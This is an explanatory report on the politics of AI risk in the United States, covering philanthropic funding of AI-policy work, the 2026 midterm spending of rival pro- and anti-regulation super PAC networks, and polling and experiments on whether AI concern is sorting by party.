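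That comparison covers only one think tank, so it cannot be used to judge the whole portfolio. A proper test would sort every policy grant by the recipient's politics, which Manifund's totals do not do. It would also have to exclude the many grants that have no political side, such as those for research on detecting when a model deceives its users. Coefficient spent $157 million on technical AI safety research in 2025, roughly half of Manifund's total for the main AI fund, though the two figures use slightly different categories.

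Good Ventures has since loosened its limits. On 1 October 2025, Coefficient said on the forum that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. This did not promise equal treatment, and in an essay published the next day on the need for more funders, Coefficient still warned that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient did not expect the change to matter much, because it could already turn to other donors.

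### Do the funders favor particular policies?

In 2023 Politico accused Open Philanthropy of buying influence in Congress. Its article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Nearly $3 million went to the first group of fellows.

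Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity in the offices of two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. Nothing in the Politico article suggests that Horizon favored one party. The critics in the article objected to what the fellows might do in those offices, where Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation".

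Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. He saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's connections with AI companies. The funder had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon made the source of the money look more distant than it was.

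Other critics focused more on the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared the worry that talk of extinction distracts Congress from present harms. She also expected a licensing system to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said that the 2017 grant to OpenAI was for safety research and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also contradicted Raji, saying that rules for frontier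 models would burden the richest companies but not smaller ones.

An August 2022 Open Philanthropy notice complicates the claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later description left out the line about shared interests. Recruiting people who care about a subject is different from telling them what to think about it, but it does influence which subjects are brought to senators.

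Politico also found advocacy for a specific form of regulation. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, wrote a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members "of both parties". RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy the same month to study risks from advanced AI. RAND said its funders cannot influence its findings, and Alstott had marked the plan as not being a RAND report.

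Berger and Oehlsen openly support regulation. They write that governments have a crucial role in reducing catastrophic risks and should use many of their powers now. They also say that they often find rules on smaller harms too restrictive and that democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states, and many Republicans would agree with both positions. Coefficient's grantees disagree among themselves. Coefficient funded one study that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and another that found the models of the time added little to the danger. Coefficient still has policy preferences, though they fit neither party's platform.

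Sacks made the broadest attack two years after Politico's reporting. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, they had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

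The amount is believable, since Manifund's figures for Coefficient's main AI fund alone come to about $565 million in less than two years. Weiss-Blatt is also right that a few people supplied much of the field's money, which makes it hard to describe the funded groups as a spontaneous popular movement.

As evidence that the donors had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent experience of economic growth, so the gap cannot show what effect the donors' spending had. Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar figure includes spending on research, which few voters have read. To support his claim, Sacks would need evidence that people's views changed after they saw the funded messages.

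Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason for doubt. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors did pay for a propaganda campaign, the public doesn't seem to have adopted its message. Adelstein may understate the overlap between the two sets of concerns, since the Alliance for Secure AI mentioned jobs in both of its advertisements. He also pointed out that rich people's belief in a risk doesn't make it imaginary.

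Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered Sacks by saying that AI "poses some unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Leaders of both parties have said such things. But Sacks had accused the philanthropy of using a great deal of money to push a policy agenda, and it could do that while having allies in both parties, as a gun-rights or climate group could.

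The donors may soon change. Smith reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and he describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives. Gifts from those executives would make Coefficient less dependent on a major Democratic donor, but would also tie it more closely to a company with its own draft AI bill. That would make Stretton's complaint about conflicts of interest stronger than it was in 2023. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

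## What happened when money for and against AI regulation entered elections?

Two networks of political committees with opposite views on AI regulation together spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterms. Federal filings show that both backed Republicans and Democrats, although one race greatly changes each network's split between the parties. Several prominent supporters of stricter rules won in November, but so did Democrats across the country, and most of the networks' ads did not discuss AI.

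### Two networks with the same design

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation under a single national framework that would override many state laws. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose the people who support those policies.

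Leading the Future is a super PAC that funds two others: Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. In mid-October 2026 a newer committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centers. An affiliated social-welfare group, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future takes its design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics in both parties. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that two consultants run Leading the Future: Zac Moffatt, who co-founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman who used to work for Chuck Schumer. With separate committees, a Democratic candidate and Trump's allies have different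 sponsors in name, though the same donors fund both.

Public First copied this structure to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, called Public First, gives money to other committees. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a social-welfare group that Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) calls bipartisan.

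### Who pays

Leading the Future has claimed more money than its federal filings show. NOTUS reported that, by the group's own count, it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total above $140 million by April. The main committee reported in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) that it received $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and spent or passed on $11 million. In the next three months it took in another $25.2 million and paid out $13.4 million. The larger totals include money raised by nonprofits that don't report to the Federal Election Commission, and some of the money may have been pledges.

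Three sets of donors gave almost all the money the network reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of technology money in politics, lists $80.8 million raised by the network as of 22 November 2026. The three sets of donors gave $75 million of that, about 93 percent, in six gifts of $12.5 million each.

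Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. In *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, Birnbaum quotes the company as saying it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Anthropic had barred the use of the money in federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed. News organisations had assumed that it would pay for election advertisements.

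Even with that restriction, Anthropic's gift could allow the group to spend more on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a social-welfare group's election work as less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit. Without Anthropic's gift, those donors would also have had to fund the education.

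Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, which would be twice the gift the company announced. The public cannot check this because the group doesn't disclose its donors.

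Public First's super PACs must disclose their donors. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $3.4 million in contributions between April and June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and he and five other Anthropic employees supplied about 93 percent of the total. Anthropic kept its own gift out of federal races, but its chief executive and staff put money into them. Of the other donors, one worked at Google DeepMind and another, who gave $5,000, worked at OpenAI.

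Donors to both networks have a financial stake in AI policy, though that doesn't make either side's arguments wrong. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans have ties to OpenAI, and Public First's critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business.

### How the money divided between the parties

The table shows the networks' independent expenditures, payments for ads and other messages that support or oppose a candidate. The figures for Leading the Future run to 22 November. The figures for its rival come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and stop at 22 October, so they leave out the last days of the campaign.

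| Independent expenditures | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Spent on the Bores race alone | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

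Both networks supported candidates of both parties, so "bipartisan" is accurate, but neither divided that support evenly. Leading the Future's network spent about 65 percent of its support money on Republicans. Its attacks all targeted one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a primary, so they could only help another Democrat. Counting both support and attacks, the network spent almost the same amount on candidates of each party, $18.5 million on Democrats and $18.8 million on Republicans.

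The network's support moved towards Republicans as November approached. Citation Needed's *Networks* recorded $7.2 million for Democrats and $9.3 million for Republicans by early July. Over the following months, the network added $3.1 million for Democrats and $9.5 million for Republicans. Roughly half of that Republican money went to one Senate race in South Carolina.

Public First appears to favour Democrats only when its support for Bores is counted. Its support for other Democrats comes to $2.4 million, compared with $6.5 million for Republicans. A critic could therefore include Bores and call the network Democratic, while a defender could exclude him and say that it favours Republicans.

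General elections are a better test of party loyalty than primaries because only they decide which party holds a seat. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), published on the eve of the vote, summarises an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. So for most of the year, both networks tried to influence whom each party nominated and stayed out of the contest between the parties.

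Both sides supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Defending Our Values spent $808,300 on him, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported in May that Leading the Future had also backed him. Hern had Trump's endorsement and was the favourite, so each side may simply have wanted a friendly hearing from a likely senator.

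Both networks supported Democrats who faced progressive opponents, so they did not divide neatly into left and right within the party. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* reports that Leading the Future helped two centrists with progressive opponents, Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who narrowly beat a progressive challenger.

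### Advertisements about almost anything else

Many of the advertisements gave voters no sign that their sponsors were concerned with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, that repeated Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that Democratic voters tended to hear that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and Republican voters that a candidate had Trump's endorsement.

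Some of Public First's early advertisements did mention technology. Ads for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, featured her work on children's online safety, and ads for Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator, featured his support for keeping advanced chips from China. Both subjects appeal to Republicans without requiring voters to think about losing control of AI.

Generic advertisements make sense for a group that wants its candidate to win, because few voters choose on AI alone. But a politician who wins with the help of these advertisements has no mandate from voters to regulate AI or to leave it alone, though the sponsors gain a legislator who knows they helped.

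### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Bores, a New York state assembly member, was the architect of the state's frontier AI law. When he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* dates the first payment, $118,350 from Think Big, to 10 December 2025. Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back AI jobs and innovation across the country.

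He lost in June. In his concession speech, he said the AI "oligarchs" who had opposed him "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" (WYSU, 2026).

Bores lost even though Public First spent about 60 percent more to help him than Leading the Future spent to stop him, so the outcome doesn't show that the attacks worked. It also doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats oppose AI regulation, since they were choosing a representative on many issues. The contest could still discourage other legislators, because anyone who sponsors an AI bill now knows that it might attract an $8 million campaign.

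Leading the Future's success brought a backlash. Public First Action's organisers credited the surge in donations at the end of June to anger at the industry's spending. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit. That was three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

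### Republican primaries in Florida and Montana

In Florida's 25th district, the Republican arm of Public First, a network that wants stricter AI regulation, spent $857,400 supporting Scott Singer and $740,300 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer became the nominee. The AI industry's network, Leading the Future, had spent more than $300,000 during the primaries supporting the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer on 3 November. This spending suggests that neither network is a front for a party.

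In western Montana, American Mission supported Aaron Flint in the Republican primary for a House seat. One of his opponents, Al Olszewski, told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with $877,000 in advertisements. "I got crushed," he said. But Flint would probably have won without the help. Olszewski lost by 30 points, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* notes that Flint had Trump's endorsement.

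Graham lost in November to a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to oppose the industry's networks, had spent more than $1 million against him and a similar amount against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the group gave $300,000 to help the woman who beat Gomez.

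### The results of 3 November

South Carolina was the main exception to Leading the Future's habit of avoiding close general elections. Its network spent $5.2 million trying to keep Republican senator Darline Graham in office, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Building the Future had reported spending $2.51 million by 1 December, all of it on Graham, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose technology platform included online protections for children and phone-free schools.

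Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Carson concluded "being pro-data center can't help you". The race is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Democrats also won in other places that Republicans had considered safe, and Graham's seat was in danger before most of the money arrived.

Counting winners gives Leading the Future the better record. At least 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But the industry's network mostly chose safe seats. Suppose that 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without any help, and that the other eight had even odds:

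40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

On those assumptions, 42 candidates would be expected to win even if the advertisements changed no votes. The real odds are unknown, but a long list of winners is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

Public First's record suffered partly because it was bipartisan. Several of the Republicans it backed lost in a year that favoured Democrats. Its successful Democrats included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws and know more about the subject than most new members of Congress. Public First also campaigned on a smaller scale than planned. Carson had told CNBC that it would spend in 50 to 60 races.

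Bloomberg reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Both totals exceed the independent expenditures in the table, since groups can also spend on issue campaigns, state races and gifts to other committees. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election.

### Did AI move votes?

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. But hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask for the single most important issue.

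Two Democratic victories give some further support to the idea that the issue of AI helped the party. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both beat Republican incumbents after using discontent over data centers against them. But Democrats won widely, and voters who dislike data centers may be thinking about electricity bills rather than AI. To separate AI's effect from the national swing, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who did not.

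Election spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, wants "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

### Pressure to choose a party

Trump's circle objected to Leading the Future almost as soon as it appeared, because it planned to help some Democrats. In October 2025 a single anonymous source "familiar with Trump's thinking" told NBC News that the companies' decision to fund a group with a former Schumer aide was "a slap in the face", and that the White House had "definitely taken notice" (*The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*).

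The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, the same amount they gave to Leading the Future. They may have wanted to reassure the President, or they may simply support him. Either way, the gift makes it harder to present them as neutral donors, although the network they funded spent millions on Democrats.

The pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer made a similar attack on Public First, accusing its Democratic arm of funding candidates who wanted to remove the President (Loomer, in *Anthropic Cash Fueling “Get-Trump” Candidates And Bankrolling Democrat Polling Machine*). She could name Democrats it supported, but a network that backs candidates in both parties will include some who oppose the President. Public First's support for the Republicans Maloy and Ricketts is evidence against her broader charge that it exists to undermine him.

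Both networks have a practical reason to put up with such attacks. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators from one party could block a bill, but Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass one that overrides state laws. Republicans will have at most 44 Senate seats in January, so that bill would need Democratic votes.

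## Could AI risk become a partisan issue?

AI risk could become a partisan issue, and it has already moved somewhat in that direction. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, though the gap was far smaller than on climate change. Each party is still divided over what to do about AI, which may slow or stop this change.

### How opinion sorts by party

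Few people have time to study a new policy question, so many follow politicians they already trust. Party cues make this easy. They can also push people away from an idea, when voters hear that the other side's leaders like it. An issue typically becomes partisan in four steps:

1. Leaders of the two parties take opposed positions in public.
2. Their supporters notice which position belongs to which party.
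3. Opinion sorts by party, mostly because people adopt their own leaders' view.
4. Politicians who cross over pay a price, such as a primary challenge or a lost endorsement. Fewer of them speak up, so voters hear a more uniform message from each party and sort further.

Political scientists writing for LSE (2019) found that party cues had less influence on opinion about a policy with an obvious ideological meaning than about an ambiguous one. Democrats in their study followed their party whether it favoured sales taxes or income taxes, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Government testing of AI models is also ambiguous, since a conservative could see it as red tape or as national defence.

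Experiments may exaggerate how much party leaders influence their supporters' views. They commonly find that partisans adopt their leaders' positions, but most of them use invented articles. When Rasmus Skytte tested party cues in real news coverage, which usually says more about the policy itself, most people barely changed their views, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. One post by Donald Trump is therefore unlikely to change many minds about AI, though years of similar posts might.

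### Climate change and Covid-19

The parties moved apart on climate change over decades. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49 percent of Democrats told Gallup that they worried a great deal about it. Since 2017 the average has been 69 percent. Over the same periods the Republican average fell from 15 to 11 percent, and the yearly share reached a new low of 6 percent in 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). The gap between the parties' averages grew from 34 points to 58.

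Republican leaders had not always opposed action on climate change. In 2008 both parties' presidential nominees promised to limit greenhouse gases. Two years later Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. His defeat is a well-known example of the political risk of breaking with one's party, though he had also angered conservatives in other ways. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*, an older commentary on work by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, concludes that voters in both parties were following their leaders. Poll trends alone can't prove this, because politicians also follow their voters.

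The partisan gap on climate change has persisted under presidents of both parties. In March 2026, 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans said that human activity causes climate change. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) quotes Pew as saying that the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016.

Covid-19 divided the parties within months. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and governors of both parties closed schools and businesses. Three weeks later, when federal health officials advised Americans to cover their faces, Trump said he would not. On 17 April, he posted calls on Twitter to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors. By that summer, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to support masks and closures.

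The change was so quick partly because leaders spoke about the virus every day to an attentive public, and because a mask let strangers guess how its wearer voted. The parties had also begun to divide over vaccines before the pandemic. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) dates a substantial part of that division to the 2010s, and notes that researchers still dispute the cause. Some blame cues from leaders, while others think Republicans and Democrats process information differently.

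AI risk resembles climate change in that the worst harm lies in the future and most people have to rely on experts to judge it. But an AI disaster could force every politician to take a side within days, as COVID-19 did. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, when Bernie Sanders promised a ban on superintelligence and Trump called the danger a hoax.

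### The party gap on AI since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports six years of answers to the same question. The table shows the share of each party that was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
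|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Biden | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | Biden | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | Biden | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | Biden | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | Trump | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | Trump | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The partisan gap in worry about AI moved by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, as Democrats became 10 points more worried and Republicans 10 points less. Sixteen of the 20 points came after the last survey under Joe Biden. Democrats also became more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, almost entirely because Democrats changed their minds. The share of Democrats who expected this rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share slipped from 70 to 68 percent.

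Concern has shifted most among the most ideological voters since 2023, rising by 18 points among liberal Democrats and falling by 14 among conservative Republicans. The theory of party cues predicts this pattern, since committed partisans tend to follow politics closely and hear their leaders first. But Pew Research Center finished its 2026 survey in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Trump's "hoax" posts, so neither can explain the reversal.

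Partisan differences over AI may arise because people trust a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures opinion daily, found that in December 2024 Republicans began to support AI development more than Democrats did. Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress a month earlier, but Trump had not yet taken office, so his policies could not have caused the change. The project suggests that support depends on how much federal power a person's party holds.

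If that is right, the gap should narrow or reverse when Democrats regain power. The gap should persist whoever governs, as it has on climate change, if opinion has split permanently along party lines. The Democratic takeover of Congress in January 2027 will be an early but weak test, because Trump will still be president.

Other surveys also show Democrats becoming more worried, but the trend among Republicans is less clear. In December 2025, 63 percent of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Worry had risen by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so any rise among Republicans must have been less than 7 points. In a May 2026 survey, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured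 some Republicans, but also gives a reason unrelated to party leaders, which is that young people, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs.

### Experiments on AI and politics

The cleanest test of party cues would be to describe an AI policy to everyone, tell a random half that Trump or one of the parties supports it, and compare the two groups' opinions. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Preemption polling toplines final* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, comes close. One question named Trump as a main proposer of a bill to block state AI laws, and about 70 percent of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to oppose the bill. But every Democrat polled was told of Trump's role, so the results don't show how much his name affected their answers.

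Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, did attach party labels at random, though to candidates and not directly to policies. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, with large samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Each person read about either a Republican or a Democratic candidate who held one of three positions:

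- AI companies should be liable for harm to children.
- Federal law should limit state regulation of AI.
- The government should speed up permits for power plants that serve data centers.

Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who would regulate AI companies, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who would. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among voters of both parties in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but Republican voters in Democratic states preferred Republican candidates who backed it.

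This suggests a Republican from a safe state could lose votes by siding with the White House. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers with "a grain of salt". Their institute also campaigns against preemption.

The closest experiment on opinions of technology policy used political arguments without party labels. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

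Suppose that Democrats heard only the pessimistic statement and Republicans only the optimistic one, and that both parties responded like the full sample. A gap would open of

6.7 − (−2.6) = 9.3 percentage points

Arguments alone could therefore divide the parties, even if nobody followed a leader out of loyalty. But in the experiment, which assigned the statements at random, reading them brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who were initially negative.

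The statements did not inspire much activism. People who read an optimistic or balanced one were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had been slow to take up AI. But the statements were about jobs and the economy, so a warning about extinction might have a different effect.

### Evidence that sorting has begun

By the autumn of 2026, the best-known leaders of the two parties had taken opposing positions. Trump rejected the danger, Democratic leaders demanded action, and the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism". That slogan is an unusually direct cue because it presents the movement behind much AI-risk work as un-American. The Los Angeles Times reported that Barack Obama wanted AI at the center of the Democratic agenda, both in Congress and on the campaign trail before the 2028 presidential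 primary.

Democratic strategists have also looked for ways to win votes on the issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises the questions in a survey by Blue Rose Research and points out that the survey's last slide identifies the messages about AI that most increase "support for Democrats". Even if the questions were fair, a party that tests such messages has a reason to emphasise its differences with Republicans.

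Voters' beliefs about the economics of AI already partly follow party lines. Sophie Borwein and her co-authors surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four groups by what they expected AI to do to prices, products and jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these beliefs matched people's existing politics, and that those who saw AI as a threat wanted rules to delay or prevent job losses. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit the division.

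Republicans who want state AI laws have met resistance from the White House. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion, Alasdair Phillips-Robins predicted that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws would deter some Republican legislators, who would not want to fight the administration. He expected many Democratic states to want to position themselves against it. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah failed two months later after the White House condemned it, and Ron DeSantis's AI bill of rights also failed in Florida. Neither man appears to have lost voters over his bill.

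Early agreement among legislators may also have been shallower than it looked. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied four state AI laws. They warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties accept a mild rule for different reasons. A Republican may vote for a transparency requirement because it costs companies little and implicitly approves their product, while a Democrat may see it as a first step towards stricter rules, so the agreement ends when somebody proposes those rules. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence, but their description fits the later disputes over audits and preemption in Congress.

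Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can set off a partisan fight: how politicians define the problem, which remedy they choose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. In Colorado, a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote in 2021, because the parties had fought over insurance regulation for years. The next year, a facial recognition bill split the Republicans, partly because it covered schools as well as the police.

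### Evidence that it may not go far

Voters do not yet clearly favor either party on AI. In July 2026, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23 percent agreed with Republicans and 22 percent with Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). The share choosing neither party was by far the highest of the 12 subjects in the survey, compared with only 24 percent on the environment and climate. Democratic leaders have spoken out more about AI since then, but later polls still found that many voters trusted neither party on the issue.

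Trump also faces competition from other conservatives whom his supporters trust. In May 2026 Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists sent him an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Fortune adds that many religious Christians regard AI as a "false god". This religious objection doesn't depend on what a president says about China, so it may be harder for him to change.

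Republican voters don't always follow the White House on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations* found that 43 percent of Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill, even though the White House had already signalled support for preemption. Many of them may not have known that, and a clearer signal might have had more effect. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026.

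Distrust of technology companies also works against partisan sorting. Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI without saying who had made them. Forty-four percent agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and almost as many disagreed. Because the statements carried no party cues, the answers roughly show which arguments appeal on their own. A Republican leader who defends AI companies has to make the less popular argument, though some voters may accept it because it comes from him.

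Leaders have begun to divide, and voters have moved a little. The partisan gap among voters is 7 points, compared with 58 on climate change. It could still widen, since the gap on climate change also started small and the gap on Covid-19 grew quickly.

### Should advocates avoid the parties, choose one, or work with each separately?

Many advocates and funders, including Coefficient Giving, have tried to keep AI risk out of party politics. Anton Leicht, who opposes a mass movement, fears that a badly run one could ruin both the experts' credibility and the public's goodwill. A case from Idaho supports the low-profile approach. In 2019 a Republican legislator presented a bill on algorithms in bail decisions as a matter of technology and constitutional rights rather than crime, and it won unanimous support. The algorithms also threatened the bail industry, whose trade association helped draft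 the bill.

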